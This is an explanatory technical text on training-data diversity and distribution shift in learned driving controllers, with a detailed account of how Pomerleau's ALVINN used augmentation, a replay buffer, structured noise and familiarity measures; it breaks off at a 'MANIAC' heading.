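# Training-data diversity and distribution shift in learned driving and robot controllers

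## What is a learned controller, and what does it mean to leave its training data?

A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into actions. The readings may be camera images, distances from a laser scanner or the joint angles of a robot arm. The action may be a steering angle, a braking force or a small movement of a gripper. Robotics papers usually call this function a policy and write it π(x) = u, where x is the sensor readings and u is the action. Programmers write an ordinary controller rule by rule, but for a learned controller they choose only the general form of the function. The function has from a few thousand to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets using examples.

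A network that keeps a car in its lane on a country road might receive thirty images a second from a single forward-facing camera behind the windscreen and produce a steering angle for each. It has no map and no written rule about lane markings. The simplest way to build such a network is to have a person drive the road while a computer stores each image with the driver's steering angle. Training a controller from recordings of an expert, usually a person, is called imitation learning. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the expert's observation.

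Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, set out behaviour cloning in four steps. The engineer collects demonstrations, chooses a form for the function, chooses a loss (a measure of how far the function's actions lie from the expert's) and then adjusts the parameters until the loss over the demonstrations is as small as possible. For the car, a natural loss is the gap in degrees between the network's angle and the driver's, averaged over all N recorded frames:

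average error = (1/N) × Σ |π(xᵢ) − uᵢ|

At a junction, the same image can call for a left or a right turn, depending on where the driver wants to go. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes the usual solution, which is to give the network a route command as a further input. The lane-keeping car meets no junctions, so it doesn't need a route command.

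### What the average leaves out

The sum in that formula includes only the recorded frames, so the average depends on the training distribution, meaning the range of situations in the training data and how often each occurs. A situation that never occurred in the recordings adds nothing to the average, however badly the network would steer in it, and one that occurred rarely adds very little.

An invented example shows how little rare situations affect the average error. Suppose the recordings hold 100,000 frames, and in 50 of them the car is partly over the lane marking because the driver swerved round a branch. A network that is half a degree off in every ordinary frame and 20 degrees off in those 50 has an average error of 0.51 degrees. A network that handled the 50 frames as well as the rest would score 0.50. An engineer comparing the two scores would see no reason to prefer either network,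 even though the first is 20 degrees off whenever the car crosses the line. Squaring the errors before averaging, another common choice, gives large mistakes more weight, but it doesn't help with situations that never appear in the recordings.

No two camera images are identical, so a network has to handle images that differ from its recordings. Small differences are usually harmless. If a bend is slightly tighter than any in the recordings, a well-trained network will normally produce a sensible steering angle, because the bend is similar to many recorded ones. For a kind of image that the recordings lack, the angle may be wrong. Many parameter settings fit the recordings about equally well but give quite different angles for such an image, and the training procedure has no reliable way to select the right one. The network still outputs an angle, with no sign that it is a guess.

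Researchers call a situation out-of-distribution when the training data contains very few or no examples of it. The boundary is not sharp, and it does not match people's sense of what is unusual. For example, a tow truck carrying a car may look ordinary to a driver but be missing from the training data. Distribution shift is a broader term for any difference between the situations a controller meets in use and those in its training data.

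Many papers use the term "covariate shift" instead, sometimes loosely and sometimes strictly. In the strict sense, the right action in each situation stays the same and only the frequencies of the situations differ. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2026) studies a case where every recorded action comes from the expert, but the situations appear in different proportions than the expert's long-run behavior would produce. A team that records only during office hours gets this kind of data set, with good driving in every frame but very little driving at dusk.

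### Four ways to leave the training data

The environment may change. A car trained on country roads may meet fresh snow that hides the markings, or enter a town where parked vans line the kerb. For a robot, the change can be much smaller. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) uses the example of an arm that must put a red block into a bowl when the table and bowl are different colours from those in training. The change can also be a new object. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, that recognising a new cup is not enough to determine how to grip it.

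The machine may change while the world stays the same. Suppose a garage replaces a car's windscreen and refits the camera ten centimetres further to the left. An image that used to come from a car in the middle of the lane now comes from a car ten centimetres to the right of the middle, so the same image requires a different steering angle. This is not covariate shift in the strict sense, and more recordings with the camera in its old position would not help. For robots, Gao and colleagues give the example of a motion that is within one arm's reach but not another's. Longer gripper fingers or a worn joint can have similar effects on a smaller scale.

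Other events are part of the normal world but rare, such as a mattress in the lane or a loose horse. A robot that clears tables may pick up thousands of cups before it finds one stuck to the table with dried syrup. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. These are hard to capture in recorded data. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are 1,000 kinds of oddity and each turns up at random about once in a million kilometres. A car then meets an oddity about every 1,000 kilometres. A team that records 100,000 kilometres will capture about 100 such events and miss roughly 900 of the 1,000 kinds. With ten times as much recording, it would still miss about 370.

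The remaining source is the controller's own errors, which cause a mismatch called policy-induced shift. If a car steers a little too far right, its camera soon records the road from beside the edge line, a view that a careful driver rarely had. If a robot hand closes slightly off-centre on a cup, the cup tilts, and the next image shows a tilted cup that no demonstration contained. The road and the cup are still the same ones that were recorded for training. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the result as states that the expert rarely or never visited, or visited only through flaws in the demonstrations. A better driver therefore leaves fewer off-centre frames for the network to learn from.

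Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, draw the main distinction between this last source of shift and all others. They argue that outside disturbances, errors in the engineers' model of the machine and uncertainty about its starting state would cause a shift even if the controller copied the expert perfectly, contrary to the common view that imperfect copying is the only cause. Copying the driver more exactly therefore reduces policy-induced shift, but not the shift caused by snow or a refitted camera.

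The sources of shift can also combine. Suppose a gust of wind pushes the car towards the edge line. The network has little experience of that view and steers badly, so the next view is even less like its training data. After a crash, it may be hard to tell whether the weather or the controller took the car out of its training data.

### Why steering differs from labelling photographs

Policy-induced shift does not occur in image classification. If a program that sorts animal photographs labels a fox as a dog, the next photograph it receives is the same one it would have received after a correct answer. The mistake does not lead to others, and the program's average accuracy on a large set of test photographs is a fair estimate of its accuracy on another set from the same source.

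With the car, the network's output affects its next input. At 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour), a car that points one degree away from the direction of its lane moves sideways by about 35 centimetres every second. The next image therefore shows the lane from a slightly different place, and the network computes its next angle from that image. Small errors can grow as this cycle repeats. Gammelli and colleagues list this as one difference between imitation learning and ordinary supervised learning, which usually assumes that training and test data come from the same source. Other differences they mention are that a machine's actions have physical limits and depend on what went before, and that the expert may have a different body from the learner, as when a person demonstrates a movement that the robot's arm cannot make.

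The same loop splits the ways of testing a controller into two. In open-loop testing the engineer feeds recorded images to the network and compares its outputs with the recorded actions of the expert. The network steers nothing, and the next image comes from the recording whatever it outputs. In closed-loop testing the controller's actions determine what it sees next, either because it drives a real machine or because a simulator computes the consequences. (Control engineers also use "open-loop" for a controller that works without any feedback from sensors, which is a different matter.)

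Open-loop testing scores a controller "under the expert's state distribution," as Guan and colleagues put it, while closed-loop testing scores it under its own. Suppose one network's steering is half a degree off in every frame, alternating left and right. A second network's steering is always half a degree off to the right, and it has never learned what to do near the edge of the road. Their average errors are identical on a recording of the expert's driving. On the road, the first car wobbles too slightly for a passenger to notice, while the second steadily curves out of its lane.

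Open-loop testing is still used because it is easy to run, repeatable and based on real images. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) accepts it as a measure of how well a model fits the recorded driving, but not of how errors accumulate, how the model interacts with other road users or how it recovers. Open-loop testing can also penalize good driving. If the recorded driver passed a parked van slowly and the network would have waited behind it, the test counts the difference as an error, even though waiting may have been just as safe.

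Closed-loop testing measures how well the car drives, which is what matters to a passenger. But most published closed-loop scores for driving come from simulators, whose images and other drivers are only approximately realistic. Guan and colleagues also list real-road trials among the closed-loop evidence, so *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), which examines one widely used driving test, slightly overstates the case when it holds that safety confines closed-loop testing to simulation. Some tests combine simulation with recorded traffic. In the one that *DriveE2E* (2025) proposes, the simulator generates new images for the car under test while the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements. The images therefore reflect the car's own steering, but the other vehicles don't brake when it cuts in.

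### Too many examples, or too few kinds?

A common and serious objection to this approach is that neural networks need too many examples to be practical in robotics. Image classifiers learned from photographs that people had already taken for other reasons, but very few people record their steering angles or the force in their fingers, so somebody has to make each demonstration. Gao and colleagues note that real attempts take time, equipment, energy and human effort, and that a failed attempt may break an object or leave the robot in a position it cannot continue from.

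In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error to raise a score. Gammelli and colleagues say that common forms of the method often need more trials than real robots can perform. Behaviour cloning learns from examples of actions that already work and usually needs far less data. For example, ALVINN, a road-following network of the late 1980s, learned from a few minutes of human driving.

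The rest of the objection depends on what counts as an example. An hour of driving at thirty frames a second gives 108,000 labelled images, but if the hour took place on one dry road at noon, most of them are near-copies of one another. A second hour on that road doubles the count but adds almost no new situations. Six ten-minute drives on different roads and in different light give as many images as the first hour and a much wider training distribution. In work on robot arms, Gao and colleagues report the same distinction between demonstrations spread over different objects and surroundings and demonstrations repeated under the same conditions. "More data" can mean either, and readers cannot tell which from the number of hours or frames alone.

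Varied data takes more work to collect, since someone must wait for rain or carry the robot to another kitchen. Demonstrations from many people also bring in differences of style and errors along with the new situations. The variety must be of the right kind, too. Recordings from a hundred towns would prepare a car fairly well for a new town, but if every driver kept to the middle of the lane, they would contain almost no images taken from beside the kerb.

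## How did ALVINN learn to drive from four minutes of human driving?

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a learned controller that steered the Navlab, a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The fullest account of it is Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992). A person drove the van for about four minutes while onboard computers trained the network, which could then steer by itself on roads of the same kind. Four minutes of careful driving contain very little variety, so Pomerleau developed methods to add more. He credits much of ALVINN's success to these methods rather than to the network's simple design.

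### The network

The van's colour camera produced images of 480 by 512 pixels. Software reduced each image to a grid of 30 by 32 brightness values, and it merged the red, green and blue channels (R, G and B) into a single number for each point:

p = B/255 + B/(R + G + B)

The formula favours blue because paved roads have a strong blue component, while grass, dirt and yellow paint do not. It also removes most shadows. A shaded patch is dark, which lowers the first term, but most of its light comes from the blue sky, which raises the second. The two effects roughly cancel.

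The 960 brightness values fed into four hidden units. Each unit multiplied every input by an adjustable weight, added the results and squeezed the sum into the range from −1 to 1. Thirty output units did the same with the four hidden values, for a total of about 4,000 weights. Pomerleau tried networks with up to 70 hidden units, but none drove significantly better. Networks with fewer than four were less accurate, especially on highways, where the lane markings take up only a few pixels of the coarse image.

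The thirty outputs stood for thirty steering directions, from sharp left through straight ahead to sharp right. The obvious training target would be a high value for the correct direction and a low value for all the others. But then a road that moves a few pixels to the right in the image can require a completely different pattern of outputs, and a network has trouble learning such abrupt changes. Pomerleau instead used a bell-shaped target. For an output unit that is dᵢ places away from the correct direction, the target value is

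xᵢ = e^(−dᵢ²/10)

If the correct direction lies halfway between two units, both have a target of 0.98, and the targets on either side fall to 0.80, 0.54, 0.29 and 0.13. A small change in the road's position now changes each target only slightly. The software fitted a bell curve to the thirty outputs and steered the van in the direction given by its peak, which could fall between two units.

Pomerleau compared this design with two others, training each on 100 images of a single-lane road and testing it on 66 images from another stretch. The design with one high value had 34% more steering error than the bell-shaped one. A network with a single output, whose value gave the steering direction, had 59% more. If some parts of the image point to a sharp left turn and others to a sharp right, the two cancel out in a single-output network and the van goes straight.

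### 1,200 synthetic roads

Pomerleau first used synthetic road images rather than human driving to train ALVINN. *ALVINN*, his 1988 conference paper, describes a larger network with 1,217 inputs, 29 hidden units and 46 outputs, which used a laser range finder as well as the camera. He trained it on 1,200 synthetic images because a useful set of real images would have to cover many roads and conditions, and moving the camera would mean collecting all of them again.

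Pomerleau randomly varied the image generator's nearly 200 settings, including the width and curvature of the road, the shadows on it and the position of the van. Because the generator had placed the road, it could compute the correct steering direction for every image, including those in which the van was off-centre.

After 40 passes through the images, the network's steering direction was within two units of the correct one on about 90% of new synthetic images. The network also steered the real van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, at half a metre per second. The laboratory's best hand-programmed system drove the same path about as accurately and twice as fast, though on a more powerful computer. That system took many months to develop, while the network trained in half an hour once the image generator existed.

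The training images also determined which features the network's hidden units detected. When all the synthetic roads had the same width, the units came to respond to whole road shapes at particular positions, but when the widths varied, a typical unit responded to just one edge of the road. An edge detector remains useful on a road of unfamiliar width, which a template of the whole road may not match.

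But the network could fail on roads unlike the synthetic ones. When the synthetic roads curved less than the real path, the network steered poorly at the path's sharp bends. Pomerleau could have added sharper bends to the images, but only after learning that he needed them. Highways and off-road terrain would have required a generator too complex to be practical. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) reports that even for the simple path, drawing the images took six hours of computing and training the network took another 45 minutes on a supercomputer.

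### Two faults in a live driver's data

Pomerleau then turned to behaviour cloning from a person driving the van, and he called training during the drive "on-the-fly" training. He also simplified the network so that ordinary workstations could run it. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that five hidden units and a single sensor were enough. In his thesis, he reduced the number of hidden units to four.

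The simplest form of on-the-fly training has two faults. One is that a good driver stays near the centre of the road, so the network sees no examples of how to return from the edge and is vulnerable to policy-induced shift. Pomerleau had already pointed out in the 1988 paper that a network needs examples of recovery as well as accurate driving.

The other fault is that the training procedure adjusts the weights as each new image arrives, so the order of the images matters. If the drive ends with a long straight stretch, many nearly identical images shift the weights towards steering straight ahead and overwrite what the network learned from earlier bends.

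Pomerleau first considered asking the driver to swerve on purpose. Someone would have to switch off the training each time the van left the centre of the road and switch it on for the return, or the network would learn to swerve too. The driver would also have to swerve in many different places, which takes time and is dangerous in traffic.

### Off-centre images without swerving

His alternative was to compute what the camera would have recorded if the van had been elsewhere on the road. In the version that the thesis describes, training repeated this cycle:

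1. The camera takes an image, and the computer stores it with the driver's steering direction.
2. Software makes 14 altered copies. Each shows the scene as if the van were up to 0.6 metres to the left or right of its real position and pointed up to 6 degrees away from its real heading. The software picks both values at random.
3. The software works out a new steering direction for each copy.
4. The original and its 14 copies replace 15 older examples in a buffer of 200.
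5. The training procedure goes through all 200 examples once and adjusts the weights.

Each cycle took about 2.5 seconds, and the network needed about 100 cycles, so training took about four minutes. It used only about 100 camera images, plus some 1,400 altered copies. Engineers now use the term data augmentation for making extra training examples by altering recorded ones and adjusting the correct action to match.

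To make a copy, the software treated the ground as flat. For each point in the new image, it calculated which spot on the ground the point would show, found that spot in the original image and used its brightness. Ordinary hills and dips caused little trouble, but tall objects were distorted. In an altered laser image, a tree beside the road appeared to lean over because the software had treated it as a mark on the ground. When Pomerleau trained networks to avoid obstacles with the laser range finder, he therefore used the measured distance to each point to decide how far to shift it.

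A more serious problem appeared at the edge of the altered images. If the imaginary van is a metre further to the right, its camera covers a strip of ground missing from the real image, which the software has to fill in. Pomerleau's first method copied the nearest visible spot on the ground, which smeared the white line at the side of the road outwards. The length of the smear correlated closely with the correct steering direction, so the network learned to steer by it. Real camera images have no such smears, so the network drove poorly.

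Road edges and lane markings usually run parallel to the road, so the better method filled each missing point from the nearest visible spot along a line parallel to the van's heading. This made the white line continue naturally. Pomerleau trained one network with each method and tested both on 100 real images of a two-lane road. The average steering error was 3.5 units with the smears and 2.2 without them, where one unit is the gap between neighbouring outputs. The first method had added variety to the training data, but its smears had also added a misleading cue that existed only there.

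### A new steering direction for each copy

If the driver was steering straight ahead, that answer is wrong for a copy in which the van appears to be 0.6 metres to the left. Pomerleau corrected it with a simple model called pure pursuit. The model takes the point that the driver was heading for, a fixed distance l ahead, and finds the circular arc that would bring the displaced van to the same point. If the van would miss the point by a distance d when driving straight ahead, the radius of the arc is

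r = (l² + d²)/2d

The formula follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The centre of the circle is directly to the side of the van, at distance r. The target point is l ahead of the van and r − d to the side of the centre, and its distance from the centre is also r. So l² + (r − d)² = r², which simplifies to the formula above.

For example, on a straight road with l = 20 metres, a copy that shows the van 0.6 metres to the left of the driver's line has d = 0.6 and r = (400 + 0.36)/1.2, or about 334 metres. The computer stores the copy with a gentle right turn of that radius instead of "straight ahead".

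The complete rule also covers copies with a changed heading, and bends:

d = cos θ × (dₚ + s + l tan θ)

Here s is the sideways shift, θ is the change of heading and dₚ is the distance by which the van would have missed the target point if the driver had gone straight ahead. On a straight road dₚ is zero, so a 6-degree change of heading with no shift gives d ≈ 2.1 metres and a radius of about 97 metres, a much sharper correction than the largest shift requires. On a bend where the driver follows an arc with a radius of 100 metres, dₚ is about 2 metres. The correct radius is then about 78 metres for a copy that shows the van 0.6 metres towards the outside of the bend, and about 142 metres for one that shows it 0.6 metres towards the inside.

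Pomerleau found that a lookahead distance of two to three seconds of travel gave stable steering at speeds from 5 to 55 miles per hour (8 to 89 kilometres per hour). He compared the model with measurements of human drivers that Reid, Solowka and Billing published in 1981. At 50 kilometres per hour, people who were a metre off their line corrected with turning radii between 511 and 1,194 metres, and Pomerleau calculated that the model would use a radius of 594 metres.

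The new steering directions for the 14 copies still depend on the driver, though. They all lead to the point the driver was steering towards, so if the driver was drifting towards the kerb at that moment, the network will learn to steer there too.

### The buffer

Each training pass covered 200 stored examples, not just the newest ones, so a long straight stretch of road could no longer dominate the training immediately. It could still do so gradually if the software replaced the wrong examples. Pomerleau tried several replacement rules. Removing the oldest examples filled the buffer with right turns during a long right-hand bend, and removing examples at random was only somewhat better.

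He then tried removing the examples on which the network made the smallest errors, to keep the difficult ones. But drivers sometimes lose concentration and briefly steer the wrong way. The network's error on such an example remains large, so the example stays in the buffer until the network has learned to copy the mistake. Also removing some examples at random reduced the problem.

Under the final, simpler rule, the software chose replacements that kept the average steering direction of the 200 examples as close as possible to straight ahead. If the average was already straight, a new example replaced an old one with a similar direction. New examples of straight road therefore replaced old ones of straight road, and the examples of bends remained. The rule assumes that left and right turns are equally common in the long run. With 15 replacements in each cycle, an example stayed for about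 13 cycles on average, or roughly half a minute of driving.

### Three networks on one path

Pomerleau tested the two additions on a paved single-lane cycle path. He trained three networks on a 150-metre stretch that ended in a long right turn. He then let each steer the van at 4 miles per hour (6.4 kilometres per hour) along a separate 100-metre stretch with a straight section and turns in both directions.

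In this closed-loop test, Pomerleau needed to measure where the van actually went. He had marked the centre of the path at one-metre intervals in paint too faint for the camera to pick up. A tube carried water from a bucket to the middle of the rear axle, so the van left a trail of drips, and he measured the distance from the trail to the marks before the water dried.

| Training method | Average position | Standard deviation |
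|---|---|---|
| Camera images only | Left the road | – |
| Camera images and altered copies | 28.9 cm right of centre | 62.7 cm |
| Camera images, altered copies and buffer | 2.7 cm right of centre | 14.8 cm |

The standard deviation measures how widely the van wandered around its average position. In the last step, the buffer reduced it by about three quarters, from 62.7 to 14.8. Pomerleau describes this as a 423% improvement, but 423% is the ratio of the first number to the second.

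All three networks trained on the same number of images, so the quantity of data cannot explain the difference. The only advantage of the second and third networks was a more favourable distribution of images. The second had one-fifteenth as many real camera images as the first, and the third had even fewer.

But the test was small, with one network of each kind on 100 metres of one path. It also does not separate the two faults. Pomerleau attributes the first network's failure to the long right turn at the end of its training, which left it with a tendency to steer right. This is the forgetting problem, and altered copies help with both forgetting and recovery because they add variety to a monotonous stretch. He did not report results for a network with the buffer but no altered copies, which would have shown how much the recovery examples mattered.

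In a later test on the same path with the same training method, the van's standard deviation over three runs was 7.2 centimetres, about half the earlier value. Pomerleau attributes the difference to fallen leaves, which had hidden much of the path during the first test. The van averaged 6.9 centimetres from the centre in the later test, compared with 5.7 centimetres when the human trainer drove.

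The training method also worked on routes other than the cycle path. Pomerleau trained separate networks to drive on dirt roads and suburban streets, beside railway tracks and along a highway, usually after a few minutes of human driving on each. He also trained a network to drive backwards by fitting a rear-facing camera and having a person reverse the van using the mirrors. The network could then reverse at 10 miles per hour, while the person could reliably keep to the path only up to 7. He did not measure all these drives with the water trail, so they are better evidence of the method's flexibility than of its accuracy.

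### Structured noise

The altered copies changed the apparent position of the van but not the scenery. A network trained on less than two miles of highway could still fail when something new appeared at the roadside. On one such stretch, grass grew along the whole left side. It formed a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the image that grew larger as the van moved to the left. The triangle's size was therefore a good guide to the correct steering direction, and the network relied on it heavily.

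Pomerleau tested this network on 180 highway images, including 32 in which a guardrail replaced the grass. The steering error on those 32 was more than twice the average, and he concluded that the van would have gone off the road there. A roadside ditch caused similar errors in another of his networks.

A longer drive might not have solved the problem. Pomerleau points out that a network can reduce its total error by using the grass on the many miles that have it, even if this causes large errors on the occasional bridge. He also wanted to keep the training short enough for an ordinary driver to do it.

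A common way to stop a network from relying on accidental details was to add random noise to each input separately. Sietsma and Dow had used this to cut the errors of a network that sorted waves by frequency from 17% to 0.5%. For ALVINN, adding this noise increased the steering error at every noise level Pomerleau tried. The noise hid the thin lane markings but not the large patch of grass, so the networks learned to steer by the grass.

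Real disturbances on a highway, such as a passing car or a guardrail, change a whole connected patch of the image at once, usually near the side. Pomerleau wrote software to imitate these disturbances and called the result structured noise. Three out of four times that the training procedure used an image, the software first altered one patch in it. It picked a starting point at random, favouring the upper corners. If the point was part of an existing feature, such as the grass, the software usually changed the brightness of the whole feature. Otherwise it usually added a new feature there, shaped to match a pattern that one of the hidden units already responded to, so that the patch would disturb the network as much as possible for its size. The correct steering direction did not change, so any reaction to the patch counted as an error.

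After this training, the network relied mainly on the line at the left edge of the lane. Its error on the guardrail images did not differ significantly from its error on the full test set. On the road, the network without structured noise drove about 4 miles (6.4 kilometres) before concrete barriers on a bridge made it swerve, and the safety driver had to take over. The network with structured noise crossed the same bridge and drove 21.2 miles (34 kilometres) at an average of 45 miles per hour. Fourteen cars passed the van without disturbing it.

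The gain from structured noise was probably large, but the 21.2-mile and 4-mile runs don't measure it precisely. The 21.2-mile run was the best with structured noise, and Pomerleau also reports two runs of just over 10 miles. On the other hand, the network without structured noise drove its 4 miles in light traffic on a stretch without guardrails, so it would probably have done worse in ordinary conditions.

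Structured noise worked because Pomerleau knew what kinds of disturbance to expect. The altered copies also relied on prior knowledge, since they required flat ground and a model of steering, as did the buffer, which required left and right turns to be equally common. *Knowledge-based Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Robot Driving* (Pomerleau, 1993), a book chapter on the same system, refers to this reliance in its title. The methods were much less useful for changes he had not built into them. For example, the 21.2-mile run ended when the road changed width.

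Snow caused a more complete failure. A network trained in sunshine, cloud or rain could drive in the other two but not in snow, and a network trained in snow could not drive without it. After the blue-weighted formula is applied, a road without snow looks brighter than its surroundings, while a road between snowy verges looks darker. Pomerleau trained one network for both conditions by combining stored images of each. He also suggested inverting the brightness of some training images to supply the missing condition without a winter drive. But his earlier work with synthetic roads had shown that learning both cases took much longer, so he preferred to train a separate network for each kind of road or weather and have other software choose between them.

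## What did early neural driving systems leave to written rules?

Pomerleau trained a separate ALVINN network for each kind of road because this was quicker than training one network for all of them. A trip across a town therefore needed several networks and a way to choose among them. If the van turned from a one-lane road onto a two-lane road, the one-lane network kept steering, and the van often strayed off the road.

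The networks also couldn't follow a route. At a fork, a road-following network often steered first towards one branch and then towards the other until the van left the road. Even a network that reliably picked one branch would have had no information about which branch led to the destination or where to stop. In *Combining artificial neural networks and symbolic processing for autonomous robot guidance*, Pomerleau, Gowdy and Thorpe (1991) used a map and written rules to make these decisions.

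### A map with trigger lines

A person following directions turns at a street sign, but software of the time could not read signs from a moving van, so the three researchers used the van's position instead. A rule such as "if you see the sign for Seneca Road, turn left" became "if you reach this point on the map, turn left".

In his thesis, Pomerleau describes the map as a grid of patches, each usually a couple of metres square, with a list of the objects in each patch. To build it, a person drove the route while software stored the road's position at every metre. A laser range finder recorded landmarks such as mailboxes and telephone poles. A person then planned the trip by placing trigger lines across the road on the map, each with a message for another part of the software, such as an instruction to slow down before a junction or a notice that the road now had two lanes. The map module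 sent the message when the van crossed the line.

The trigger lines were useful only if the software had an accurate position for the van. The van's inertial navigation system, which works out position from the vehicle's own motion, drifted by about 1% of the distance travelled. After half a mile (800 metres) the error would be about 8 metres, which could make the van turn in the wrong place and leave the road. To correct the drift, the software removed sideways errors on the assumption that the driving network was keeping the van on the road, and it compared the landmarks in the laser images with those on the map.

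### The rules for choosing a network

Five driving networks ran at the same time on images from three sensors. Each sent a steering direction to a program called the arbitrator. A map module also sent a direction, calculated from the stored positions of the road. On ordinary stretches of road, the arbitrator used the direction from the network that matched the road type on the map. At junctions, it used the map module's direction.

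A separate priority rule applied to the obstacle-avoidance network. Pomerleau had trained this network to steer straight ahead when the way was clear and to swerve when something blocked it. "Straight ahead" therefore meant only that there was nothing to avoid, even if the road was curving.

Suppose the van is on a two-lane street that bends gently to the right. The two-lane network outputs a gentle right turn, and the obstacle network outputs straight ahead. Averaging the two would take the van wide, so the arbitrator uses only the two-lane network's output. When a parked car comes into range, the obstacle network's output changes to a sharp left, and the arbitrator switches to it because avoiding a collision is more urgent than staying in the lane. Once the way is clear, the obstacle network outputs straight ahead again, and the two-lane network steers the van back to its lane. It can do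 this because its training included camera images that software had altered to show the road as seen from off-centre.

The complete system drove half a mile through a suburban neighbourhood from one house to another. It passed through three junctions onto three different roads, swerved around parked cars and stopped one metre from its destination. On this trip, the map supplied the turns and the stopping place, and the obstacle network handled the parked cars, which a map made in advance could not include. One successful trip doesn't show how often the system would have succeeded.

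Rules also made the system easy to extend. An engineer could train a new network by itself and then write a rule stating where it applied and what priority it had. The main alternative was a gating network, an additional network that receives the same image as the others and produces a weight gᵢ for each one. The combined output is then

o = Σ gᵢoᵢ

where oᵢ is the output of network i. Adding a new driving network to such a system meant retraining the gating network on examples from every kind of road. Someone would have had to drive all the roads again or store a large number of images from each. The weights also compare the networks only with one another. If none of the networks suits the road, the gating network still combines their outputs into a steering direction, with no warning that all of them are wrong.

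But the rules depended heavily on the map. Pomerleau thought this reasonable for rural mail delivery, where a van follows the same route every day, but not for a trip with instructions such as "go about a half mile and turn left". The map also had no trigger lines for temporary roadworks. In addition, the rules gave full control to one network at a time. If a camera network and a laser network were both trained for one-lane roads, the map gave no basis for choosing between them, even though the camera was of little use at night. Another rule could have covered night driving, but someone would have had to think of it and supply the information it needed.

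### Judging a network by the shape of its output

Pomerleau therefore looked for signs in the networks themselves that an image was unlike their training images. His simpler method checked the bell-shaped pattern that each network had learned to produce across its thirty output units. If the pattern was misshapen, the network was probably unreliable on that image.

The software first found the perfect bell curve closest to the actual outputs. It then added up the squared differences between the two:

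E = Σ (netᵢ − netᵢ*)²

Here netᵢ is the total input to output unit i before the unit squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, and netᵢ* is the total input that would produce the perfect curve. A high E means the output is badly shaped.

Basing the measure on the totals from before the squeezing made a large difference. If one unit outputs 0.95 instead of 0.99 and another outputs 0.50 instead of 0.54, both outputs are too low by 0.04, but the total entering the first unit is too low by about 0.81 and the total entering the second by only about 0.05. When trouble began, the bell curve usually lost its peak first. Outputs there are close to 1, so a measure based on the squeezed outputs would hardly register the change.

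To test the method, a person drove the van along several hundred metres of road while the software recorded both the person's steering and the network's. The test was open-loop, meaning the network did not control the van. E rose and fell with the network's steering error, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation averaged 0.82 over a number of trials on different types of road.

The method reduced the need for an exact map. At a fork, the network's output had two peaks, one for each branch, and E jumped. The arbitrator used this jump to detect that the van had reached the junction. The map module then needed to supply only a coarse instruction such as "turn right", and the arbitrator selected the peak on the right. The van drove a 400-metre course with three junctions this way.

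The shape of the output also helped the arbitrator choose between networks. On 20 images of a one-lane road, a network trained for such roads produced nearly perfect curves, while a two-lane network did not. On 20 images of a two-lane road, the results reversed. When the camera signal failed during a drive on a one-lane road, the arbitrator switched smoothly to a network that used the laser. Pomerleau also proposed using E to set the van's speed, so the van would slow down on confusing stretches.

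The method failed on an image that was unfamiliar but still gave a clear steering direction. He had trained one network on artificial two-lane roads with unbroken lines. When he removed a long section of the right-hand line, the network's output was slightly closer to a perfect bell curve than for a normal image. Steering straight ahead was a reasonable response, but on a real highway the gap might have been the exit the van was supposed to take.

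The method was also hard to apply to other tasks. Linden and Kindermann had found in 1989 that networks trained to recognise handwritten digits often classified random patterns as a particular digit with high confidence. Pomerleau's explanation was that only a few points separate a 5 from a 6, so a random pattern may happen to contain the points that determine the answer. In road images, many features each contribute a little to the steering direction, so a clear peak usually means that they indicate the same direction. Even in driving, the method needed the bell-shaped target. In networks trained to produce one high output and 29 low ones, the correlation between E and the steering error averaged only about 0.3.

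### Rebuilding the image from four numbers

His other method tested whether the input image was familiar. ALVINN reduced each image of 960 points to the values of four hidden units. Four numbers can't describe every possible image, so during training they come to represent features that are common in the training images, such as the positions of the lane lines. If software rebuilds the image from those four numbers, the result should roughly match the original only if the scene is familiar.

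Pomerleau first tried working backwards from the steering output, adjusting the image until it would produce a perfect bell curve there. Because many different views of a road call for the same steering direction, the resulting image blended several roads and did not closely match any real view.

A better version used the hidden values directly. It ran the first layer of the network in reverse:

rᵢ = f(Σ wᵢₕoₕ)

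where rᵢ is the rebuilt brightness of point i, oₕ is the value of hidden unit h, wᵢₕ is the weight between them and f is the squeezing function. The software then calculated the correlation between the real and rebuilt images and subtracted it from 1. The resulting reconstruction error was 0 for a perfect match and 2 for a perfect negative. It had a correlation of 0.76 with the steering error on the same road as before, compared with 0.87 for the shape of the output. Part of the shortfall probably came from false alarms. For example, the reconstruction error rose on a left bend that was sharper than most in the training data, although the network steered correctly there.

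In the version that worked best, Pomerleau added 960 outputs to the network and trained it to reproduce the input image as well as give the steering direction, a design called an autoencoder. The correlation with the steering error rose to 0.92, compared with 0.90 for the shape of the output in the same network. In a small demonstration with artificial roads, the network also filled in the missing section of the right-hand line, and subtracting the rebuilt image from the real one showed exactly where the gap was. Pomerleau suggested that a written rule could use this to recognise an expected exit, but he had not yet tried it.

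The difference between 0.92 and 0.90 on one stretch of road is too small to show which method is better. The test road also included two forks and a two-lane section, which were very different from the one-lane road the network was trained on. These obvious changes probably account for much of both correlations, so the results are weaker evidence about subtle changes.

Checking the output tends to miss strange images that still produce a normal-looking output, while checking the reconstruction error tends to raise false alarms over harmless things, such as an unusual building beside the road. Pomerleau thought that combining the methods might work best. Modern methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, covered in a later section, make the same two kinds of mistake.

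### MANIAC

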